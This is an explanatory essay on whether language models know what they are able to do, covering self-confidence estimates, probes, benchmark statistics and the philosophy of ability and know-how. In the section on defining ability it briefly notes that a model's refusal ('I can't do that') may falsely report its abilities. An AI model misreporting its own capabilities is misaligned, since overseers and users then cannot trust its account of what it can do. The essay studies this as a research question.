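# What it would mean for a neural network to know what it is able to do

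## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models are programs that produce text, including working computer code, in reply to text they are given. They succeed at some tasks and fail at others, and anyone deciding whether to give a model a task would like to know beforehand whether the model will succeed. One way to find out is to ask the model, which will answer, often with a probability. But it is unclear whether that answer expresses knowledge, and what the model would have to know for it to do so.

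In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models for such probabilities. Each model received a written description of a task to do in a terminal (a text window for giving a computer commands) and had to estimate its chance of success before it could open a file or run anything. On a task named "token-auth-websocket", Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough to run on a consumer device, gave an average estimate of 88% and failed all 32 attempts. A system with an 88% chance of success should fail about one time in eight. If the estimate were right and the attempts independent, the chance of 32 failures in a row would be 0.12³², or about 3 in 10³⁰.

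A much larger model, GLM-5.2, read the same description, also estimated 88%, and solved the task in 26 of 32 attempts, so its estimate was about right. But because two models of very different ability gave the same estimate, that estimate may reflect only how difficult the task seems from its description. Suvarna and colleagues chose this task as an illustration, and the small model's estimate was more accurate on another task, "mlflow-register", where it gave 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts. Across the 89 tasks of the benchmark that contains both examples, the small model's average estimate exceeded its success rate by 41 percentage points, compared with 15 for GLM-5.2.

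### Five claims in one sentence

Someone who says that a model "knows what it can do" may have any of these claims in mind:

1. The model can do the task.
2. The model knows how to do the task.
3. The model knows that it can do the task.
4. The model takes on tasks of this sort only when it can do them.
5. The model can predict what it will output when it gets the task.

A model is able to do a task when it would reliably succeed if it tried, under stated conditions. These include the tools it may use, the time it has and the number of attempts that count. By this standard, GLM-5.2 can do the websocket task and Qwen3.5-9B cannot.

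Know-how is knowing how to do something. Intellectualist philosophers hold that it is knowledge of a fact about a way to do the thing, and anti-intellectualists deny this.

Knowing that one can do something is also different from being able to do it. Many people could float on their backs in salt water without knowing it, because they have never tried and nobody has told them. A model that solved the websocket task nearly every time, but estimated its chance of success at 20% whenever asked, would be in a similar position.

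The claim about taking on tasks concerns what a model does when it has a choice. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models programming contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, and told them the result of each contract they accepted. Each model could do half of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon accepted only about half of the contracts, but its stated chances of success changed much less and remained far too high. A model that declined everything would satisfy the claim as worded without having any information about its own abilities, so a useful version has to require that the model accept the tasks it can do and decline the ones it cannot.

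Self-prediction need not include predicting success. A model might correctly predict that its program will begin by loading a certain library, but be wrong about whether the program will work. Conversely, a beginner playing a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without being able to predict any of his own moves. Some researchers also ask whether a model has privileged access to itself, meaning a way of learning about itself that an equally informed outsider lacks.

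### What a language model is, and what a probe reads

A language model is a neural network, a large calculation that passes numbers through many layers of simple connected units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains the basic terms. The strength of each connection is called a weight. Developers set the weights by training, in which they run the network on enormous amounts of text and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, such as medical images or sample conversations. Because it changes the weights again, fine-tuning can change what the model is able to do, what it outputs about its abilities, or both.

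When someone uses a trained model, the weights normally stay fixed. The person supplies a prompt, the text the model should respond to, and software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, and each layer computes a new list from the lists it receives. These intermediate numbers, called activations, last only for the current task, whereas the weights carry over from one task to the next. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same prompt can produce a working program on one attempt and a broken one on another. Researchers therefore tend to measure what a model can do as a success rate over many attempts.

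Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates the difference this makes with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube". A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before correctly answering the coffee bean. Any statement about a model's abilities therefore has to specify, among other conditions, whether the model may reason first.

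Reasoning also makes it hard to measure in-advance confidence, the probability of success that a model states before it attempts a task. A model that reasons privately before it replies may solve the task in that reasoning and base its estimate on the solution. Barkan and colleagues therefore turned hidden reasoning off when they asked models about short programming tasks. The estimates came before any attempt, but from models under a restriction that ordinary users would seldom impose.

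Researchers can also bypass the model's stated answer and look at its activations. A probe is a simple classifier that they train to read some property off those numbers. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, built probes for success on mathematics and programming problems. They had each model answer every problem several times, 50 times for the smaller models and 5 for the largest, and recorded whether it succeeded. They also saved the activations at one of the last tokens of the prompt, before the model had produced any output. Call that list of activations h. A linear probe multiplies each number in h by a weight of its own, adds up the products and a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability:

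p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The researchers adjust w and b until p is high for problems that the model solved and low for problems that it failed, then test the probe on problems not used in the fitting. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built their linear probes differently. They averaged the activations for trivia questions that a model went on to answer correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction, and the probe's prediction is how far the activations for a new question lie along it. They also tested these probes on other sets of factual questions. With either method, the probe is separate from the network and does not change how it runs. An accurate probe shows that the activations carry information about likely success, but it does not show whether the network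 uses that information.

### Knowing a fact and having a disposition

Propositional knowledge is knowledge of facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives the example of knowing that Ithaca is in New York State. Most accounts require more than a true belief. A contestant who picks New York at random from a list of fifty states has the right answer but does not know it, because only luck connects her answer to the fact. The same worry applies to GLM-5.2's estimate of 88%, which was close to the truth, because we don't yet know what made it close.

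A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Glass is disposed to break when something hits it, even if nothing ever does. Some dispositions keep a thing within its limits. A household fuse melts when the current rises above a set level, which protects the circuit's wiring, but nobody would say the fuse believes anything about wiring. With people, it can be hard to tell whether a belief is involved. If a swimmer always stays near the shore, watching her on an ordinary day would not show whether she believes that she tires quickly or has a habit that she has never thought about.

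### Scoring a model's estimates

Researchers judge stated probabilities by their calibration and their discrimination, which are easy to confuse. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match actual success rates. A calibrated model succeeds on 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance of success. Discrimination is how well the estimates separate tasks that will succeed from tasks that will fail. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) traces both ideas to psychology and neuroscience, and calls discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity".

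The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the average score over every pair made up of one task the model solved and one it failed. A pair scores 1 if the solved task had the higher estimate, ½ if the two estimates were equal and 0 otherwise. Chance would give an AUROC of 0.5, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose three models each attempt ten tasks and solve five, so each model has 25 pairs of one solved and one unsolved task. The table also gives the Brier score, a common overall measure that averages the squared difference between each estimate and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better.

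| Model | Estimates on the 5 solved tasks | Estimates on the 5 failed tasks | Mean estimate | Success rate | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | all 50% | all 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Inflated | all 95% | all 85% | 90% | 50% | 0.36 | 1 |
| Inflated, with two errors | four at 95%, one at 85% | four at 85%, one at 95% | 90% | 50% | 0.38 | 0.8 |

The flat model is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates are useless for choosing between tasks because they are all the same. The inflated model is badly calibrated, yet its estimates pick out exactly the tasks it will solve. An outsider who had watched the inflated model could learn to read its 95% as "yes" and its 85% as "no", but could not reinterpret the flat model's single estimate in this way. The Brier score still favours the flat model. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, criticises a standard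 calibration measure for the same reason, using a hypothetical model that reports 90% confidence in every answer and gets 90% of them right.

Real models show similar patterns, though less cleanly. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and then had it try to settle them. On the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, its mean estimate was 61.7%, but it settled only 9, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for answering 50% every time. Its estimates still ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. It settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. The AUROC is a rough estimate because there were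 only nine successes and several shared a method of proof.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the opposite pattern. GPT-5.2-Codex judged finished software repairs that another copy of the same model had written. Its estimates of success averaged 73%, but only 35% of the repairs worked. The AUROC was 0.58, which could not be distinguished from chance with 100 tasks. Rescaling the estimates with a simple formula cut the average gap between stated and actual success from 0.42 to 0.01. The rescaled estimates were almost perfectly calibrated but still of little use for predicting which repairs would work. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates, made before any work began, were neither well calibrated nor much better than chance at predicting which attempts would succeed. They averaged 99%, against a success rate of 22%, with an AUROC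 of 0.53.

### Two questions

The first question is what kind of state a model's knowledge of its own abilities would be. It might be a true and well-founded belief that the model can do certain things, a disposition to attempt those things and leave others alone, or some other internal state that tracks its chances of success. The second question is whether the answer changes how one should test for this knowledge. Researchers already ask models to state their confidence as a percentage, offer them tasks they may decline, fit probes to their activations and have them predict their own outputs. The choice of test hardly matters if the three states always occur together. But if a model can have one without the others, a good score on a test is evidence only for the kind of knowledge that test can detect.

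## What it is for a network to be able to do something

A model that reports "I can do this" is right only if it can, so checking the report requires a definition of ability. Harding and Sharadin define an ability as something a system would reliably succeed at if it tried (*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, 2024). They arrived at this definition by working out what is wrong with simpler ones.

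### From one success to reliable success

The crudest test is to give the model one query, under one set of conditions, and see whether it succeeds. Harding and Sharadin compare this to handing a man a single vase to find out whether he can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. He might be right by luck. They also imagine UNIFORM, a program that ignores its input and picks each token uniformly at random from its vocabulary. UNIFORM could output a correct proof by chance. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would produce any particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. Nobody would conclude from this that it can do mathematics, so an ability has to involve reliable success over a range of suitable queries.

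A failure can also be misleading. Kevin may be an excellent judge of vases but get one wrong because he is distracted or the light is bad. Cognitive scientists call what he is able to do his competence, and what he does on a given occasion his performance. A language model's performance varies a great deal with what Harding and Sharadin call background conditions, such as the wording of the prompt or the rule for picking tokens. Some researchers have raised models' scores on abstract puzzles just by changing how the software splits the input into tokens. Harding and Sharadin think such changes bring out an ability the models already had.

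These points suggest an analysis that they call orthodox, because they believe most machine learning researchers assume it:

*A model is able to do a task if and only if there are some background conditions in which it reliably succeeds across queries for that task.*

Harding and Sharadin reject this because a model can succeed by coincidence while doing something other than the task. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model correctly outputs 57, but by copying the number rather than adding. This case alone is not a counterexample to the orthodox analysis, since the same instruction would produce a wrong answer to 20 + 20. But the analysis puts no limit on the background conditions, which can include a different prompt for each query. Someone could write a prompt for each sum that tells the model to output the right total. A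 model that could only copy would then get every sum right, and the orthodox analysis would imply that it can add.

Memorisation causes the same problem without any trickery. Kevin might have seen all the test vases before, with their labels. Harding and Sharadin cite evidence that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect questions. They also cite a study of BERT, an earlier language model that scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from another. BERT relied largely on shortcuts, such as answering yes when the statements had enough words in common, and it did worse on examples the researchers wrote to make those shortcuts give wrong answers.

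### Adding "if it tried"

Harding and Sharadin repair the orthodox analysis by adding a conditional to it. On their account, a model is able to do a task if and only if there are some background conditions in which this conditional holds reliably across queries: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it was directed at the task, then the model succeeds. They call being directed at the task "trying", without assuming that a model has intentions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts the same definition.

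Harding and Sharadin test whether a model is trying to do a task by changing the input, because a good explanation of what happened also predicts what would have happened in other circumstances. The output should change when the input changes in a way that is relevant to the task, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant. A model that is adding 23 and 34 should give a different answer if 23 becomes 24, and the same answer if "What is 23 + 34?" becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model told to output 57 whatever the question fails the first check. A model told to output a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second, because its answer will usually change even though the sum has not.

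To evaluate a model, researchers would collect outputs for many queries under several sets of conditions, discard those that fail this test, and calculate the success rate on the rest. Developers fine-tune models to decline harmful requests, and afterwards a model may seldom produce hate speech. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly changes how often the model tries, without changing its chance of success when it does try. That would explain why a clever prompt or a little more fine-tuning can bring the behaviour back. It also means that when a model declines a request by saying "I can't do that", this may be a false report of its abilities.

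They acknowledge that the test cannot distinguish two tasks that always require the same outputs, and that for some tasks any change to the input is relevant. In such cases they suggest examining the network's internal computation. The test can also mistake a failed attempt for not trying. If a model adds unreliably, it may answer 57 to one wording of a sum and 58 to another. Because the answer changed although the sum did not, the test counts the model as not trying and leaves its mistakes out of the calculation.

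Such cases are probably common. Educational tests treat a person's slips as random noise, which averages out over many questions. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that language models violate this assumption, because wording, settings and context shift their scores systematically. They write the score on question i as

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here θᵢ is the underlying ability on that question. The next three terms are shifts due to the wording x, the settings h (such as how randomly tokens are picked), and the context c, and ε is random noise. A benchmark usually contains only one wording of each question, so we cannot separate θ from s using a model's score on it.

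### Failing when one tries, and being unable to try

Philosophers have defined human abilities with conditionals for more than a century, and the standard objections apply to models too. The simplest definition, which goes back to G. E. Moore, is that someone is able to do a thing if and only if she would do it if she tried. J. L. Austin's counterexample is a good golfer who misses a putt. He tried and failed, so the definition implies that he was unable to hole it, but he is still able to hole putts like that one. Harding and Sharadin avoid this objection by requiring only that the model succeed reliably when it tries.

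Keith Lehrer's counterexample, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* quotes, is more difficult. A man has a pathological aversion to red sweets. He would take one if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to make that choice, so he lacks the ability even though the conditional is true. Harding and Sharadin accept that a model could be in this position. If fine-tuning against hate speech worked perfectly, no prompt could get the model to try to produce it. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems right to say that the training removed the ability. For such cases, they suggest a further requirement that the model must have some action practically available to it that would result in its doing the task. For a model that outputs only text, an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it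 out.

Trying to do something can also get in the way of doing it. *Are Abilities Dispositions?* describes a brilliant poet who tries for days to write and fails, then has a poem come to her while she does the dishes. Vetter rejects the reply that doing the dishes is her way of trying, because abilities would be too easy to have if anything that helps to bring about a performance counted as trying. People who cannot swim would then be able to swim because they can take lessons, and people who cannot jump three metres would be able to because they can get on a trampoline.

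The poet is less of a problem for Harding and Sharadin, since trying in their sense depends on what explains the output and requires no prior effort or intention. Fine-tuning closely resembles the swimming lessons, since it can give a network an ability it lacked. Harding and Sharadin deal with this by treating the fine-tuned network as a different model. They add that needing very little training is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability.

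### Whose ability, and in what circumstances?

A trained tennis player who is miles from any court, without a racquet, is still in one sense able to serve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a general ability. At the service line with a racquet and ball, she would also have the specific ability to serve. Harding and Sharadin mainly analyse general abilities, but they also recognise abilities that are specific to the setting in which people use a model. They imagine a filter that blocks every harmful output before it reaches the user. The model keeps its general ability to produce such outputs, but the model and filter together cannot deliver them. A model that has memorised the answers to a set of questions lacks the general ability to answer questions of that kind, but it has the specific ability in a workplace where only those questions come up.

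Whether the filter is part of the model or part of its circumstances depends on where we draw the model's boundary. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the function that its architecture and weights compute, and they count everything else, including the prompt and any tools, as background conditions. They consider this boundary largely conventional, and suggest treating a feature as part of the model to the extent that it stays the same in every evaluation. If the software around a network becomes complex enough, they would count the combination as a new model.

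This choice affects the measured scores. Most systems that carry out long tasks combine a network with a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and returns their results. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analyses a leaderboard for software repairs. Where a network appeared with more than one scaffold, its best and worst scores were a median of 15.6 percentage points apart. Repeat entries of the same network and scaffold differed by a median of 5.4 points, so chance and small updates probably do not explain the whole gap. But the scaffold may not explain all of the rest, because the teams chose what to submit, and a team with a better scaffold may also have put more work into everything else.

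The scaffold can even change which network looks best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how closely rankings of the same networks agree across scaffolds. Agreement was 0.85 on one benchmark, CORE-Bench Hard, but 0.15 on another, OnlineMind2Web, though the second figure is very uncertain. The paper recommends testing networks with several scaffolds to learn about the networks themselves, and treating the scaffold as part of the system to learn about a product.

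How much reasoning a model is allowed to do matters at least as much. In *More compute, more capability*, Britain's AI Security Institute measured models' time horizons on hacking tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it has an 80% chance of completing. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. But on a health benchmark, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget.

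A model may also assess itself under different conditions from those in which it works. The models that Suvarna and colleagues tested, for example, made their estimates without the terminal they then used for the tasks. An estimate that is right about the network alone could be wrong about the network with a terminal.

### A dart player who hits half the time

Even when the system and the conditions are fixed, there may be no clear answer to whether the system is able to do something. Boylan (2024), in *Knowing How Is Knowing How You Are (or Could Have Been) Able*, describes Carol, who has no special talent for darts. From an ordinary distance she hits the board half the time and misses it completely the other half. It seems too generous to say that she is able to hit the board, because hitting it is not under her control. But it also seems wrong to say that she is unable to, because "she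 isn't able to hit it, but she might" sounds contradictory. Boylan calls such claims indeterminate, meaning that neither the claim nor its negation is clearly true, even when we know all the relevant facts.

Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, treats similar cases differently. Ginger makes one basketball free throw in ten and is about to take a shot. Asked how likely she is to be able to make it, people naturally answer 10%. If ability required control, the answer should be zero, because she clearly lacks it. Mandelkern concludes that anyone who tries to do something and succeeds was able to do it. On this view, there is a 50% chance that Carol can hit the board on her next throw, and the throw may show that she could.

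Boylan, in *Does Success Entail Ability?*, had already argued against the conclusion that success proves ability, using the example of a darts player who always hits the board but cannot control where. If the board is divided into a million numbered regions, the player is certain to hit one of them. If success proved ability, there would be a particular region that the player is able to hit on this throw, which is hard to believe. *Ability and Possibility* offers a compromise in which statements about ability have two readings, and accidental success is enough for only one of them. The dispute is about specific abilities. Mandelkern expects everyone to agree that doing something once does not prove a general ability to do it.

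A language model is like Carol in that the software picks tokens partly by chance. If the model is just the weights, this chance is outside it, like the wind in an example from Schwarz's *Ability, control, and chance*. There, a machine aims its darts predictably but fires them through unpredictable wind, and Schwarz is not sure whether it has the ability to hit the bullseye. With a language model, we can remove the chance by having the software always take the most probable token. The same prompt then leads to the same output every time, apart from small numerical differences between runs, so a network that had solved a problem half the time would now solve it always or never.

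### A task solved in 30% of attempts

Suppose that a model solves a task in 30% of single attempts, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%. The chance of at least one success in ten is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.3)¹⁰ ≈ 97.2%

The chance that all ten succeed is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million.

Whether this model is able to do the task depends on which figure one uses. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) calls the chance of at least one success a measure of "capability" and the chance of succeeding every time a measure of "reliability". By these definitions, the model is very capable but very unreliable. Harding and Sharadin make reliability part of the ability, and a 30% success rate would seldom be reliable enough. But they allow the standard to vary with the task. For example, people may be concerned if a model produces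 hate speech in even one situation.

One success in ten attempts is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. If a program has automatic tests, a user can run the model ten times, keep a version that passes, and end up with a working program 97% of the time. That figure describes the model together with the tests. A user who cannot check the results and picks one at random gets a working program only 30% of the time.

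There also has to be a limit on the number of attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) judges whether a model can solve a problem by whether it succeeds within a large number of attempts, and also limits how many times the model may interact with its environment in each attempt. But if attempts are independent and each has probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which approaches 1 as k grows for any p above 0. With unlimited attempts, even UNIFORM could solve any problem that has a written answer.

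*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds for a single attempt instead. It counts a model as incapable of solving a problem if its success rate is below 0.023, and as capable if the rate is at least 0.125. The 30% model is well above the upper threshold, which is set so that eight attempts produce at least one success on average. A model exactly at that threshold would still fail all eight attempts about a third of the time (0.875⁸ ≈ 0.34). A model could also be capable of every step of a task but incapable of the whole task. If a task has five independent steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, it completes all five with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024.

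The lower threshold comes from the statistical rule that after n failures and no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Qwen3.5-9B failed the websocket task 32 times out of 32, so its true success rate could be as high as about 9%. By the standards of Wang and colleagues, this result rules out calling the model capable of the task but does not establish that it is incapable.

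All of this concerns a single task. A 30% average across many tasks could mean that the model always solves three in ten and never solves the rest, in which case ten attempts are no better than one. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts, and it succeeded all 20 times on 47.5% of the tasks. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would have succeeded all 20 times on only about 0.03% of them. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of single attempts and at least once on 89.4% of the tasks, but all 20 times on only 10.9%. So about 70% of Opus 5's successes came from tasks it did every time, compared with about 20% of Qwen3.8-27B's.

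### What a report of ability has to specify

The report "I can do this task" is true or false only once the task, the conditions, and the required success rate are settled. Context often settles them. A user who asks whether a model can fix a bug usually means this bug, with the model's current tools, on the first attempt. Researchers who score such reports have to specify these things themselves. The table shows how the truth of the report depends on what they specify, for the model that succeeds in 30% of single attempts.

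| What the model has to do | Chance | True if 12.5% is enough? | True if 50% is enough? | True if 90% is enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed in one attempt | 30% | Yes | No | No |
| Succeed at least once in two attempts | 51% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Succeed at least once in ten attempts | 97.2% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Succeed in all of ten attempts | 0.0006% | No | No | No |

Changing the conditions has the same effect. AISI measured one model's horizon on hacking tasks at 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and at 4 hours with 50 million. Suppose the model reported that it could do hacking tasks that take a skilled person two hours. If 80% success is enough to count as being able to do them, the report would be true with the larger budget and false with the smaller one.

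Giving the chance of success as a percentage avoids having to set a threshold for what counts as "able", but the task and conditions must still be specified. If the model in the table gave its chance of success as 30%, it would be right about a single attempt. If the user planned to run it ten times and keep whichever program passed the tests, the correct answer would be 97%.

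## Knowing how to do something: a fact, an ability, or neither

Whether a network that can do a task also knows how to do it depends on what know-how is. If know-how is simply an ability, the network has it, but need not know anything about itself. Some intellectualists, however, hold that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact about what one is able to do. If they are right, a network that knows how to do a task already knows something about its own abilities.

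### Ryle's regress

The debate goes back to the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he attacked the idea that people act intelligently by first considering some facts and then acting on them. He objected that one can also consider facts intelligently or stupidly. To consider them intelligently, one would first have to consider some further facts, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out one version of this as an argument against intellectualism, with three premises:

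1. Anyone who does something uses her knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something is knowing a fact.
3. Using one's knowledge of a fact requires contemplating that fact.

Suppose a cook makes an omelette. She uses her know-how, which by premise 2 is knowledge of a fact, so by premise 3 she has to contemplate that fact. But contemplating is also something she does, so she has to use her knowledge of how to contemplate, which requires contemplating another fact. The series never ends, so she could never make the omelette. People do make omelettes, so at least one premise is false. Anti-intellectualists reject premise 2.

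Intellectualists instead reject premises 1 and 3. Someone who trips over a step does not use any knowledge of how to tumble, although a clown who tumbles on purpose does. Premise 1 is therefore plausible only for intentional actions, and people often contemplate facts unintentionally. The philosopher Carl Ginet has a simpler objection to premise 3. A person leaving a room turns the doorknob and pushes without thinking about it, yet she is using her knowledge that this will open the door.

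Anti-intellectualists can restart the regress with a weaker premise, that using knowledge of a fact requires knowing how to use it. Cath (2019), in *Knowing How*, explains that this is tempting because someone who knows plenty of relevant facts may still pick the wrong one, or fail to see how the right one applies to her situation. Intellectualists answer that the picking and applying can eventually be automatic. A computer's processor, for example, carries out a stored instruction without needing a second instruction for how to do so. They add that if using knowledge of a fact were always a further action, using an ability would be one too, so Ryle would face the same regress.

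In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, Julia Tanney objects that an automatic mechanism for applying a fact doesn't explain the person's success. If something unintelligent can apply the fact correctly, it is unclear why we need the fact to explain intelligent action. This objection has less force for a neural network, because researchers can sometimes trace the mechanism and check whether it uses a stored fact.

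According to Small (2017), in *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How*, Ryle wanted to explain what makes an action intelligent, and his target was the view that a separate mental cause makes it so. On this reading, he may not have been arguing about premise 2 at all, and he would have objected equally to a theory on which the cause is some state other than knowledge of a fact. He also distinguished skill from blind habit, so he did not count every ability as know-how. Philosophers nevertheless use "Rylean" for the view that know-how is an ability or a complex disposition rather than knowledge of a fact.

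The regress is a good argument against the idea that using knowledge always takes a separate act of thought. But intellectualists can drop that idea and keep the rest of their view.

### Stanley and Williamson's analysis

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived intellectualism in 2001. Bzdak (2008), in *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, quotes their analysis of the sentence "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle". In general terms, it is this:

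*S knows how to do A if and only if, for some way w that is relevant in the context, S knows that w is a way for S to do A, and S thinks of this fact under a practical mode of presentation.*

A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. Someone can think of the same woman as "my neighbour" and as "the mayor" without realising they are one person. Similarly, Hannah might think of a way of cycling as "what that man over there is doing", or she might think of it in the way that guides her own movements when she rides. Only the second is a practical mode of presentation.

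Stanley and Williamson's main argument for this analysis comes from grammar. "Hannah knows where to find a newspaper" means that she knows a fact that answers the question of where she can find one. "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" appears to have the same structure, so it should mean that she knows a fact that answers the question of how she could ride one. She doesn't need to know every answer, just as somebody can know how to make pasta while knowing only one recipe.

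In such sentences, "how to ride" can mean how Hannah herself rides or how people in general do, and it can mean how one could ride or how one ought to. Stanley and Williamson analyze the reading about how Hannah herself could ride.

One objection is that other languages work differently. French speakers say that Marie *sait nager*, literally "knows to swim", with no word for "how". Russian has a separate verb for know-how, and a Russian speaker can say without contradiction that John knows how to play the piano but lacks the know-how this verb describes. Carlotta Pavese, who wrote the main Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on know-how, replies that the first half of that sentence may mean only that John knows how people in general play the piano.

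Cath discusses an objection that matters more for neural networks. Even if the grammar shows that know-how relates a person to a fact, the relation may not involve belief, justification or any other feature of ordinary knowledge. Stanley and Williamson need the further premise that "knows" means the same thing in all these sentences. Without that premise, their argument would leave open whether a network with no beliefs could know how to do a task by storing information about a method.

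### Knowing the facts without knowing how

Suppose a swimming instructor points at someone in the pool and correctly tells a beginner that she could swim that way too. The beginner believes him, so she now knows, of a certain way of swimming, that it is a way for her to swim. But she would still fail a swimming test, so this knowledge is not enough for knowing how to swim.

Ryle described a similar problem with reasoning. A student understands the premises of an argument but does not see that the conclusion follows. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. He accepts this too, but still does not draw the conclusion. More facts of this kind will not help, because he lacks the ability to make the inference. A language model could be in the same position if it accurately repeated a description of a sorting method from its prompt and then sorted a list wrongly.

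Stanley and Williamson reply that the beginner knows the fact but does not think of it under a practical mode of presentation. Critics complain that this notion is obscure, or that it presupposes the know-how it should explain. In *Practical modes of presentation*, Glick (2015) argues that the notion cannot adequately solve the problem. In *Ryle vs. intellectualism*, Brandt (2025) claims that Stanley and Williamson never give a clear account of know-how, and that their disagreement with Ryle is therefore less clear than most philosophers assume.

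Pavese tries to make the notion of a practical mode of presentation precise by comparing it to a computer program. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations a system can carry out and specifies how to combine them. A machine that can add but has no operation for multiplying cannot execute the instruction "multiply 6 by 4", but it can execute "start with 0 and add 6 four times". For this machine, only the longer program represents the task practically. A machine with a multiplying operation could use the shorter one.

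On Pavese's model, any system that represents a task practically is able to do it. The beginner does not represent swimming practically, because "that way" does not break it down into movements she can make. The model is much clearer than the original notion, but it gives ability a large role. A Rylean could say that the ability to carry out the steps turns the beginner's fact into know-how, and that the fact adds little.

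Stanley later suggested a way to do without practical modes. When the instructor says that the beginner "could" swim that way, this is true only if it means that she could after training. To know how to swim now, she would have to know that she could swim that way in her present physical state, and she can't know this because it is false. Pavese responds with the case of Mary, a skilled swimmer who loses her memory and forgets how to swim, though her body has not changed. Mary watches a recording of herself swimming the day before, and someone tells her that she can swim that way in her present physical state. She believes this, but she would drown if thrown into the pool.

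The case works only if Mary is still able to swim, and Boylan denies that she is. He argues that ability depends on what people know as well as on their bodies. A hiker may be fit enough to walk back to camp, but if she has forgotten the route, she is not able to lead the group there. Harding and Sharadin's definition of ability supports him, since Mary would not succeed if she tried.

### Know-how without ability

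In Boylan's version of a well-known example, the pianist Rachmaninov breaks a finger and permanently loses the agility he needs to play his Third Piano Concerto. He remembers perfectly how he used to play it. It seems that he still knows how to play the concerto but is not able to. If so, knowing how to do something cannot be the same as being able to do it.

Many Ryleans reply that know-how requires success only in normal circumstances. On this view, Rachmaninov still knows how to play after injuring his hand, because he would play well if it were uninjured. The same reply applies to a cook who knows how to make Christmas pudding after an explosion has destroyed the world's sugar, and to a network that knows how to fix a program but has lost access to the terminal it needs.

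Other cases are harder to deal with in this way. Cath describes Louis, a mathematician who knows an algorithm for finding any digit of π. He seems to know how to find the 10⁴⁶th digit, but the calculation is too long for any human, so he would not succeed in any normal circumstances. Boylan imagines a gymnast, Frederica, who invents a new move while taking an experimental drug that makes her stronger. After she stops, she still knows how to do the move and could teach it to another gymnast on the drug. But she can no longer do it herself, and being off the drug is her normal condition.

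People disagree about whether a ski instructor knows how to do stunts that he has taught for years but has never been able to do. Farkas (2018), in *Know-How and Non-Propositional Intentionality*, mentions a survey in which 81% of respondents said that he does know how. The philosopher Ellen Fridland finds it obvious that a gymnastics coach in a similar position does not know how to do the move she teaches. Stanley eventually decided that the instructor knows only how one *ought* to do the stunt. Farkas concludes that the ordinary notion of knowing how is too unstable for such cases to settle the debate.

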